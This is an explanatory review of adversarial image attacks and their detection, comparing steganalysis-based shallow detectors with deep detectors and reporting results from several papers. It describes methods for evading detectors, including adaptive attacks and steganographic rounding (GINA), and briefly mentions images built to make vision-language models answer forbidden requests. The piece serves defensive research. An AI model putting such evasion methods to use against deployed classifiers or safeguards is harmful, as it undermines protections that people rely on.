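# Detecting Adversarial Images with Ensembles of Different Classifiers, and Whether Shallow Detectors Can Beat Deep Ones

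## What is an adversarial image, and how is a detector of them judged?

An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", to a picture. The classifiers discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups working independently in 2013 with an effective way of computing attacks on neural networks. It adds that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

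Making a classifier label altered images correctly has proved so hard that some researchers settle for detecting them. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that labels each incoming image as clean or tampered with. Researchers differ on whether one detector is enough or several built on different algorithms catch more, and on whether a detector needs to be a deep network.

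### A panda and the network that misread it

The standard example of an adversarial image is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, a deep network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. They then moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, choosing the direction separately for each value. A person sees the same panda in both pictures, but GoogLeNet's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

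In this example, GoogLeNet is the target classifier, the network that the attacker wants to mislead and that a detector would protect. The perturbation is the difference between the original picture and the altered one. A detector cannot compute this difference because it receives only the altered picture.

The panda's perturbation is so faint that saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it. Such a file stores each value in 8 bits, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is smaller than the smallest step the file can record. Some other adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the print with a phone.

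Goodfellow and colleagues explain how many small changes to an image can add up to a large effect on a network. One unit of the network multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes the total by $w^\top\eta$. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the total increases most when each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the total rises by 10.5. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the total would typically change by about 0.03.

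Tanay and Griffin objected to this account because the unperturbed total $w^\top x$ also grows with the number of values. They proposed that the boundary between two classes is tilted and lies close to the region that natural images occupy, so a short step in the right direction crosses it. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, see this proposal as a reason to hope that detection can work, because if adversarial images leave the natural region in a consistent direction, a detector can learn that direction.

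### How large may the change be?

Most research on attacks limits the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines the three usual measures of size. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed.

The three can rank the same two perturbations differently. CIFAR-10, a common test collection, holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 255.

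| Change to one CIFAR-10 image | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 | 8 | 443 | 1,024 pixels |
| One pixel moves by 200 in each of its three colours | 200 | 346 | 1 pixel |

By Euclidean length the single bright dot is the smaller change. By $L_\infty$ it is 25 times the larger.

Papers also measure these limits on different pixel scales, which makes them easy to misread. Metzen and colleagues used $L_\infty$ limits of 1 to 4 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. Such a large limit was workable because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily through that much noise.

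Experiments limit the size of a perturbation by convention, but the limit is not part of the definition of an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* calls the belief that it is a common misunderstanding. A whole-image perturbation makes a faint change to most or all pixels and stays under a limit, while a patch visibly covers a small region with whatever the attacker likes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana and photographed it again, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

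### What the attacks optimise

Nearly all the attacks in the detection literature start from the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a label the attacker chose. Five families of attack are common.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the panda attack. It takes a single step that raises the network's error as much as a linear approximation allows within an $L_\infty$ limit: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$, where $J$ is the error on the true label $y$.
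- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, climbs the same error in several smaller steps and clips the result back inside the limit after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the same plan, with a projection onto the set of allowed images, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) sets out.
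- DeepFool looks for the shortest way out of the current class. It treats the network as linear around the image, steps just over the nearest class boundary and repeats until the real network's label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$ in its $L_2$ form. The term $\ell$ is high as long as some other class outscores the target label, and a search picks the constant $c$ that balances closeness against success.
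- A patch attack maximises the expected log-probability of the target label over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that one patch works nearly anywhere.

These aims lead to different changes in the image. FGSM changes every image by the maximum amount allowed, even when a smaller change would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the CW attack, notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. DeepFool stops as soon as the network's label changes. CW has a setting, $\kappa$, that makes it continue until the network gives a wrong label with high confidence.

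In Metzen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM was the weak attack, DeepFool was relatively strong, and BIM was somewhere in between. Larger perturbations misled the classifier more often and were also easier to detect. A detection score therefore means little without the attack and its limit on perturbation size, and a high score against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works.

### What "shallow" refers to

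Claims that a simple detector beats a deep one are hard to compare because papers in this literature use "shallow" for three quite different kinds of detector.

In one sense, a shallow detector is one that runs a classical algorithm on hand-designed statistics computed directly from the pixels. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe how the image's energy divides between coarse shapes and fine detail, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, two cover edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a reference set of normal images. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, then decides whether the image is adversarial. Another version uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Neither version uses any information about the target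 classifier.

Other detectors also run a classical algorithm, but on deep features, meaning the activations of a neural network's hidden layers. The final decision is simple, but a deep network does most of the computation before it. ENAD, for example, combines two distance-like measures and a one-class support vector machine, all computed on the target classifier's layers. Yang and colleagues nonetheless list it among the methods that rely on the input image alone, which shows how easily the categories are confused.

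Some authors use "shallow" to mean a neural network with few layers. Yang and colleagues count a network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, among their shallow classifiers. The detector that Metzen and colleagues built is also small compared with the network it protects, but it branches off from the middle of a 32-layer classifier and so starts from features that many layers have already computed. Only the added part is shallow, so it would be misleading to call the whole detector shallow.

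If a support vector machine on deep features outperforms a deep detector, the features may be the reason, but deep features can't explain the same result from a support vector machine on 51 pixel statistics. A detector that uses the target classifier's deep features also needs access to that classifier's internals, which a customer of someone else's system won't have. It is clearest to call a detector shallow when a classical algorithm such as a support vector machine, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or logistic regression makes the decision, and to name its features every time. A deep detector is a many-layered network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The small two-layer network fits neither label and is best described by its size.

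Simple classifiers can be fooled too, whichever meaning applies. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of the digits they had altered with FGSM at a limit of 0.25. They note that FGSM involves no approximation for a linear model, so it finds the most damaging change within its limit.

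### An attacked classifier or an edited photograph?

The term "tampering" is similarly confusing. In image forensics, it means editing a photograph so that people will believe something false about the scene, for example by splicing a politician into a crowd or cloning grass over an object. Forensic methods look for traces of such editing. An adversarial perturbation instead changes a machine's output while leaving the scene looking the same to a person.

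Either can occur without the other. The toaster sticker lay on a real table in front of a real camera, so the photograph is authentic and unedited, and a perfect forensic tool should pass it. The panda file was doctored, but nobody would dispute what it shows. Success at catching one kind of tampering is therefore not evidence of success at catching the other. The two problems do overlap when the forensic tool is itself a classifier, because an attacker can then add a perturbation to an edited photograph to make the tool report it as genuine.

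### Detection rate, false positives and AUROC

A detector usually gives each image a score, and its user picks a threshold above which it flags the image as adversarial. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so it is easy to make either one look good by itself. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors that rely on a trained neural network and found that, on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of clean ones.

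The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For example, suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%.

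A detector can rank images well and still misclassify many of them. Yang and colleagues trained their two-layer network on CW images and tested it on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The AUC was 99.19%, but the accuracy was only 86.17%. The detector ranked nearly all the images correctly, which suggests that its threshold was poorly set for an attack it was not trained on.

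AUROC also doesn't show where a detector's errors fall. A detector that ranks 95% of adversarial images above every clean image and the other 5% below every clean image has an AUROC of 95%. So does a detector that ranks 5% of clean images above every adversarial image and the other 95% below every adversarial image. If no false alarms are allowed, the first detector still catches 95% of adversarial images, while the second catches none.

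That difference decides whether a detector is usable, because attacks are presumably rare. Research test sets are usually half clean and half adversarial. Yang and colleagues used 3,000 of each per attack, and the "detectability" that Metzen and colleagues report is accuracy on such a mixture. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which gives 95% accuracy on a balanced set. If only one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the same detector wrongly flags about 53 clean images for every adversarial image it catches.

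| Out of 1,000,000 images | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 950 |
| Clean | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, about 1.9%. In general, with a share $p$ of adversarial images, detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $F$, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real here, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. With the CIFAR-10 result of 70% detection at 40% false positives, only about one alarm in 570 would be real. The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Metzen and colleagues consider a face-recognition system that calls for a person to check an identity, and a vehicle that returns control to its driver. At a 5% false-positive rate, either system would do this for one clean image in twenty, which is too often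 to be practical.

The detection rate also depends on whether we include altered images that fail to change the target classifier's answer and so do no harm. Metzen and colleagues left these images out when they tested an attacker who also targets the detector, because that attacker could otherwise be counted as successful for submitting an unaltered picture.

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker attacks the target classifier without accounting for any detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner call these zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, while Metzen and colleagues call them static and dynamic. The more familiar terms "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) and "black-box" (little or none) don't capture this distinction, because an oblivious attacker often has white-box access to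 the classifier but ignores the detector.

The step from one to the other can be short. Metzen and colleagues changed what BIM maximises to a weighted sum:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{classifier}} + \sigma\,J_{\text{detector}}.$$

The first term rewards the attacker when the classifier mislabels the image, and the second when the detector judges the image clean. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a change of at most 1 in 255, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier labeled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. After the detector was retrained against this attacker, its accuracy stayed above 70%. Scores against an oblivious attacker are thus an upper bound on security. Carlini and Wagner treat passing that test as a minimum requirement, and a detector that fails it needs no further testing.

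An attacker between these two knows what kind of detector is in place but can't inspect it. In Carlini and Wagner's version, this attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data and makes images that fool it, which often fool the real detector too. Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial image made for one model to mislead another, even when the two differ in design and training data. It can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had also trained on adversarial images. Images made for the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while images made for the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

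"Transfer" can also mean moving a detector from one network to another, as in the title of *GraphRectify* (2026), or from one attack to another. Transfer in this sense concerns how well a detector generalises. The threat to a group of detectors comes from transfer of the images themselves, since an image that evades one member may also evade the rest.

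## Can statistics computed from the pixels reveal adversarial noise?

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary-looking file, for example by changing some of a photograph's pixel values by one. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. A steganalyst normally has only the suspect image, not the original, just as a detector receives only the altered panda. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial images as a sort of "accidental steganography", and Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore tried steganalysis on them in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018).

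Steganalysis works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. Brightness changes slowly across a wall or a cheek, so a pixel's neighbours usually give a good estimate of its value. A steganographer changes pixels to encode a message, and an attacker changes them by following the target classifier's gradient. Both kinds of change are largely unrelated to the surrounding pixels, so they make the estimates worse.

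One difference from steganography should make adversarial noise easier to detect. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* that a steganographer tries to produce images that nobody can tell from untouched ones. An oblivious attacker only wants a wrong label and has no reason to keep the pixel statistics natural. Schöttle and colleagues therefore expected steganalysis to work best on large perturbations, which are also the hardest for robust classifiers.

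### From an image to 50 numbers

SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) is a family of features that researchers developed for steganalysis and later applied to edited photographs. In *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues use a version that reduces an image to 50 numbers in four steps.

1. A high-pass filter removes most of the scene. It runs along every row and, separately, down every column, and leaves a residual $r_i = x_i - 3x_{i+1} + 3x_{i+2} - x_{i+3}$. The residual is zero wherever brightness is constant, rises steadily or follows a parabola.
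2. Quantising and truncating simplify the residual. The program divides each value by 4.5, rounds it, and replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Only three values remain.
3. The program counts co-occurrences. It looks at every run of four neighbouring residuals and records how often each of the $3^4 = 81$ possible patterns occurs, as a share of all runs. It does this horizontally and vertically for both the row residuals and the column residuals, which gives four tables.
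4. Merging by symmetry shortens the result. The table for row residuals read horizontally joins the one for column residuals read vertically, and the two crossed tables join each other. Within each merged table, a pattern shares one entry with its mirror image and with their negatives. That leaves 25 entries per table, or 50 in all.

A row of eight pixels from a smooth part of a photograph shows the effect. In the right-hand column, an attacker has raised or lowered each value by 2.

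| Step | Clean row | Altered row |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 100, 102, 104, 107, 110, 113, 115, 117 | 102, 100, 106, 109, 108, 115, 113, 115 |
| Residuals | −1, 1, 0, 1, −1 | 11, 1, −12, 17, −13 |
| Divided by 4.5 and rounded | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, −3, 4, −3 |
| Truncated | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 1, −1 |
| Runs of four | (0, 0, 0, 0) twice | (1, 0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, 1, −1) |

The absolute values of the filter's weights add up to 8, so changing each pixel by at most 2 can shift a residual by as much as 16. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times the size of the change. In a smooth area, even a change of 1 per pixel therefore moves a typical residual by about one quantisation step.

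The evidence of alteration is how often each pattern occurs across the whole image, because neither of the altered row's patterns is proof by itself. For example, a clean photograph with a sharp edge, say four pixels at 100 followed by three at 200, has residuals of 0, −100, 200 and −100. These truncate to (0, −1, 1, −1), which also occurs in the altered row. A classical algorithm such as a support vector machine (SVM) learns from many examples how the pattern frequencies differ between clean and altered images. Strongly textured areas contribute little evidence, because their residuals are already large and truncation hides any further change.

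Liu and colleagues used a larger version of SPAM. It takes plain differences between adjacent pixels, ignores those larger than 3 in magnitude, and estimates the probability of each difference given the previous two. This gives $7^3 = 343$ probabilities for the horizontal and vertical directions together and another 343 for the diagonals, or 686 numbers per image.

The spatial rich model (SRM) estimates each pixel in 45 different ways. Some of its predictors are linear filters like the one above, and others take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals. SRM quantises each residual at several step sizes and counts runs of four as before, which produces 34,671 numbers. Using many predictors helps because a perturbation that happens to agree with one estimate will probably disagree with another.

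### One filter, one score

Schöttle and colleagues used a linear filter from the early days of steganalysis, which is far simpler than either model. It estimates each pixel as half the sum of its four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal neighbours. The detector averages the differences between actual and estimated values, with more weight on pixels in flat surroundings, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST digits, and no clean test image exceeded it.

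The attacker used PGD against two networks, an ordinary one and one that had also trained on adversarial images. The attacker knew everything about each network but ignored the filter. The table shows the share of adversarial images that the filter caught.

| PGD limit (0 to 1 scale) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
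| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained network change more pixels in a uniform way, so the altered pixels stay closer to the filter's estimates and are harder to detect. But this network classifies moderately perturbed digits correctly, and it starts to fail at roughly the perturbation limits where the filter starts to work. When Schöttle and colleagues gave it only the images the filter had not flagged, accuracy stayed at or above 96% at every limit. With the ordinary network, accuracy fell as low as about 50%, because a range of small perturbations fool the network but go undetected by the filter.

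The filter succeeds partly because MNIST images have blank backgrounds, where noise stands out. A limit of 0.10 also allows pixel changes of about 25 steps out of 255, far more than most attacks on photographs need. At 0.05, or about 13 steps, the filter caught nothing. Schöttle and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say it can't reliably detect changes to large connected regions.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a similarly small test for photographs. It adds up the squared changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels and divides the total by the sum of the squared pixel values. On a photograph of peppers, FGSM with a limit of 16 out of 255 raised this ratio to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on how the program computes the gradient. PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum size changed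 the ratio by only about 1%, so the ratio responds to how abruptly a perturbation varies, not to its size.

Corbino demonstrated this on only one photograph, and clean photographs differ a great deal. Gravel has much more variation between neighbouring pixels than a clear sky, so a threshold that tolerates gravel might miss an attack on the sky. Corbino also notes that PGD misled the classifier more convincingly than FGSM while leaving a weaker trace, and expects an attacker who minimises the ratio to leave an even weaker one.

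### Rich models on photographs

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 40,000 ImageNet photographs and VGG-16 as the target classifier. For each attack, they trained a separate detector on 25,000 photographs and their adversarial versions, and tested it on 10,000 others. Each detector combined the votes of many Fisher linear discriminants, which are classifiers that each draw a linear boundary using a random subset of the features.

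They also built weighted versions of the features, which count a pixel more heavily if an attack is likely to change it. To estimate that likelihood, they attacked the target classifier, in most cases towards 100 randomly chosen wrong labels. The weighted versions therefore depend on the target classifier, while plain SPAM and SRM use only the pixels. The figures below average the accuracy on clean and adversarial images.

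| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Weighted SRM | SVM on deep features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 2 of 255 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 83.0% |
| BIM, limit 2 of 255 | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepFool | 85.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 59.3% |
| CW | 68.7% | 89.5% | 92.9% | 52.6% |

The table contains no deep detector. Liu and colleagues left out detectors that use a second neural network because Carlini and Wagner had found them the least effective kind of defence. They compared their method only with an SVM that takes activations from the target classifier's late layers as input. Their method's better results show that pixel statistics can be better input for a classical algorithm than those deep features, but not that they beat a deep detector.

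False alarms are also a problem. The plain SRM detector for CW caught 90.9% of adversarial images but flagged 11.9% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 130 would be real.

Liu and colleagues found that their features work poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. With the filter described above, a CIFAR-10 image has only 832 horizontal runs of four residuals per colour to spread across tens of thousands of counts.

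CW and DeepFool are hard to detect partly because they make small changes, but where the changes fall seems to matter too. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found the same ranking of attacks with a very different measure. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and measured how far an image lies in CLIP's feature space from the region towards which attacked images drift. The AUROC was 93.9% for FGSM but only 66.3% for CW and 66.8% for DeepFool. They relate this difficulty to how closely a perturbation correlates with the picture. Changes that follow the picture's own edges are much less conspicuous than noise spread evenly over a sky.

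### The missing deep detector

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, made the comparison that Liu and colleagues had left out. They trained three detectors on the same 15,651 pairs of ImageNet photographs and FGSM images, with EfficientNet-b0 as the target classifier. Two were linear classifiers, one using SRM features of the image's brightness and the other using 18,157 features from a colour version of the rich model. The third was SRNet, a deep network designed for steganalysis. SRNet learns its filters from the data, whereas earlier networks of this kind used fixed, hand-made ones (*Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, 2025).

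The next table gives the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. Like CW, the DDN attack searches for a change that is small in $L_2$, but DDN produces whole-number pixel values directly.

| Attack | SRM, brightness only | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| CW | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

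The deep detector outperformed the other two on every attack. It beat the colour model by 3 to 12 percentage points, and the colour model beat the brightness-only SRM by 11 to 16 points while using about half as many features. The choice of hand-made features therefore mattered at least as much here as the choice between a shallow and a deep detector. All three detectors were trained only on FGSM images, yet they caught the other attacks at similar or higher rates.

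Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' results with SRM. Against FGSM at a limit of 2, Liu and colleagues' SRM detector caught 97.9% of adversarial images while flagging 2.4% of clean ones, whereas Bonnet and colleagues' caught 72.0% while flagging 5%. Differences in how the two groups report scores don't explain this gap. Bonnet and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. Their attacks were finer, because they enlarged each FGSM perturbation only until the label changed, and they rounded every adversarial image to whole pixel values, as any ordinary image file requires.

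Rounding can undo a faint attack, as it would in the panda example. If a detector is trained on unrounded adversarial images, it might learn to recognise the fractional pixel values that many attack programs produce. It would then score very well but have no practical use.

### Steganography for the attacker

Rounding also gives the attacker an opportunity, because each fractional value can go to more than one whole number. Bonnet and colleagues choose the changes $\ell_i$ to the pixel values that minimise

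$$\sum_i w_i(\ell_i) + \lambda L(\ell).$$

The quantity $w_i$ comes from steganography and estimates how conspicuous a change to value $i$ would be. The term $L$ is negative as long as the target classifier assigns the wrong label. A search finds the smallest $\lambda$ at which the image is still misclassified, so that concealment gets as much weight as possible.

They tried several cost functions. MiPod sets the cost at $\ell_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the local variance, so changes in textured areas have a lower cost. GINA also divides the cost of a change by nine if the change has the same sign as the average of the changes already made around it, in space or in the other colour channels. This undermines residual filters, because the residual stays the same when all the pixels in a run of four rise by the same amount.

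| How the attacker rounds a PGD image | Mean $L_2$ change | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| MiPod, four options per value | 114 | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| GINA, two options per value | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, four options per value | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

With GINA, the colour rich model flagged about as many clean images as adversarial ones, so it was no longer useful. SRNet did better but still missed most adversarial images in the four-option setting. The probability of fooling both EfficientNet-b0 and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. The disguised images contain larger changes than the plain PGD images, but an $L_2$ of 232 spread over 150,528 values is only about 0.6 of a brightness step per value, and people still can't see the changes.

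Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. But their experiment gave the defender no chance to respond, since none of the detectors had been trained on disguised images. Retraining, which they left for future work, might recover some of the loss. The attacker, however, used only published knowledge of steganography, not the detectors' weights or gradients.

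Liu and colleagues had hoped that a detector without a neural network would be safe from gradient-based attacks. GINA evades such a detector without computing its gradient, and Lorch and colleagues have built a gradient attack that works on SPAM features.

### Newer statistics, from 51 features to kurtosis

Rich models remain useful in steganalysis, their original field. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), an SVM with SRM features detected pictures hidden inside other pictures with over 99% accuracy for every hiding method tested except an older one, for which accuracy was 80%. But hiding a whole picture means embedding far more information than hiding a short text, so these results don't imply that SRM would do as well against a faint adversarial perturbation.

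Yang and colleagues detected adversarial images using 51 pixel statistics, which raises the question of whether detectors need thousands of features. When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy was between 97.8% and 98.4% for their SVM and between 99.5% and 99.9% for XGBoost. When they trained on one attack and tested on others, average accuracy fell to about 96.9% for the SVM and 95.2% for XGBoost. They say XGBoost generalises better, which is true of its AUROC but not of its accuracy.

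The most informative features were the share of energy at medium frequencies, the entropy of the frequency spectrum and the directions in which brightness changes. Removing the 14 least useful features reduced performance by about 5%. Yang and colleagues also tested their features on images designed to make vision-language models answer forbidden requests. Accuracy was 86.8% when changes to each pixel were limited to 16 out of 255 and 98.2% with no limit, so larger changes were again easier to detect.

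Yang and colleagues' SVM scored 98.4% against CW with 51 features, while Liu and colleagues' SRM detector scored 89.5% with 34,671. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different images and attack settings and Yang and colleagues had only 1,200 test images per attack. Given Bonnet and colleagues' experience with SRM, it would be worth repeating the test with finely tuned, rounded attacks before attributing the SVM's higher score to its features.

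Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear boundary can separate clean from adversarial images in their feature space. But the proof only draws a boundary halfway between one clean image and its altered copy, which is possible for any two distinct points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and whether one exists has to be tested experimentally.

Other recent work looks at the shape of a distribution as well as its average and spread. The mean is a first-order statistic and the variance a second-order one. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, is third-order. Kurtosis is fourth-order and measures how much a distribution owes to rare extreme values:

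$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

A detector that uses only the mean and variance can miss a few sharp spikes in a spectrum. Suppose 50 of 100 frequency coefficients equal 1 and the other 50 equal −1. The mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the kurtosis is 1. If instead 98 coefficients are 0, one is about 7.07 and one is about −7.07, the mean and variance are still 0 and 1, but the kurtosis is 50.

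Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, use this to harden detectors of AI-generated pictures, which is a different task from catching adversarial noise. The attacker wants a synthetic picture to pass as a real photograph. In the attack they studied, the attacker adjusts the picture generator until its output deceives a substitute detector, instead of adding noise to a finished image. Six of the seven recent detectors they tested scored 66% or less on such pictures, and the best, D³, scored 81.9%.

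The modified D³ reached 97.15% with features up to the fourth order, compared with 85.3% up to the first, 79.0% up to the second and 79.6% up to the third. The large gain from adding kurtosis, the fourth-order statistic, is only indirect evidence for pixel statistics, because the modified D³ applies its frequency transform to three sets of deep features rather than to pixels. Better evidence comes from an older detector that reads frequency coefficients directly. Adding the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each frequency band reduced the attack's damage to its recall (the share of fakes it catches) from 88.4% to 9.8% in the most severe case.

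Shahjahan and colleagues attribute the gain to regular spikes in the frequency spectrum, which image generators leave when they enlarge small grids of numbers into full pictures. A photograph with adversarial noise never went through that process, so there is little reason to expect the same spikes in it. Their one test on pictures with adversarial noise, using the RAID collection, is consistent with this. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures, rose only from 0.857 to 0.873.

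They also tried attacking the new features. Matching the kurtosis of real photographs in each frequency band reduced the improved detector's recall by about 30%, although they describe the experiment as preliminary.

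## Do shallow detectors beat deep networks on the same images?

SRNet, a deep network designed for steganalysis, detected more adversarial photographs than linear classifiers that used hand-designed pixel statistics. Many shallow detectors use deep features instead, and whether these detectors beat a deep network depends heavily on the kind of image.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between two detectors is fair only if both are trained on the same data and tested on the same images, against the same attacks with the same size limits, and at the same false-positive rate. The images matter because noise that stands out on a blank MNIST background may be hard to detect in a photograph of gravel.

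Training data matters because some detectors learn from adversarial images and others only from clean ones. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) call the first type supervised and the second unsupervised. They tested eight detectors on the same four image collections and describe this as the first experimental study of its kind. They point out that Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017 but did not compare the detectors' performance.

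A detection rate can mislead without the false-positive rate, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a detector's scores for clean images follow a bell curve, and its scores for adversarial images follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations. With a threshold that flags 1% of clean images, the detector catches 57% of adversarial ones. With a threshold that flags 10%, it catches 89%. A reader who saw only the detection rates would think the second came from a much better detector, though both came from the same one.

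In *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), AEAE, a detector that uses a neural network, caught 95.7% of adversarial images on average, 25% more than NSS, a detector based on the statistics of natural scenes. But the detection rates can't show which detector is better, because AEAE also raised more false alarms than most of its competitors, and NSS was trained on adversarial images while AEAE was not.

### An early deep detector

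Metzen and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network can detect adversarial images well when it has plenty of training data. They froze the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier, made an adversarial version of each of 45,000 training images, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the originals from the adversarial versions. For most attacks, the detector worked best when its input came from a middle layer of the classifier, where the activations already describe abstract features but still have the image's full resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked better.

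The detector's accuracy was above 80% against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against every attack that pushed the classifier's below 10%. Those attacks didn't try to evade the detector. As described earlier, an adaptive attacker brought the detector's accuracy close to chance.

Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector on 10,000 larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with VGG16 as the target classifier. Accuracy was at least 85% in every case except one, a version of BIM with an $L_2$ limit of 400, where the detector did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 recognised the smaller perturbations with 78% accuracy, so they did leave detectable traces that the first detector had failed to learn.

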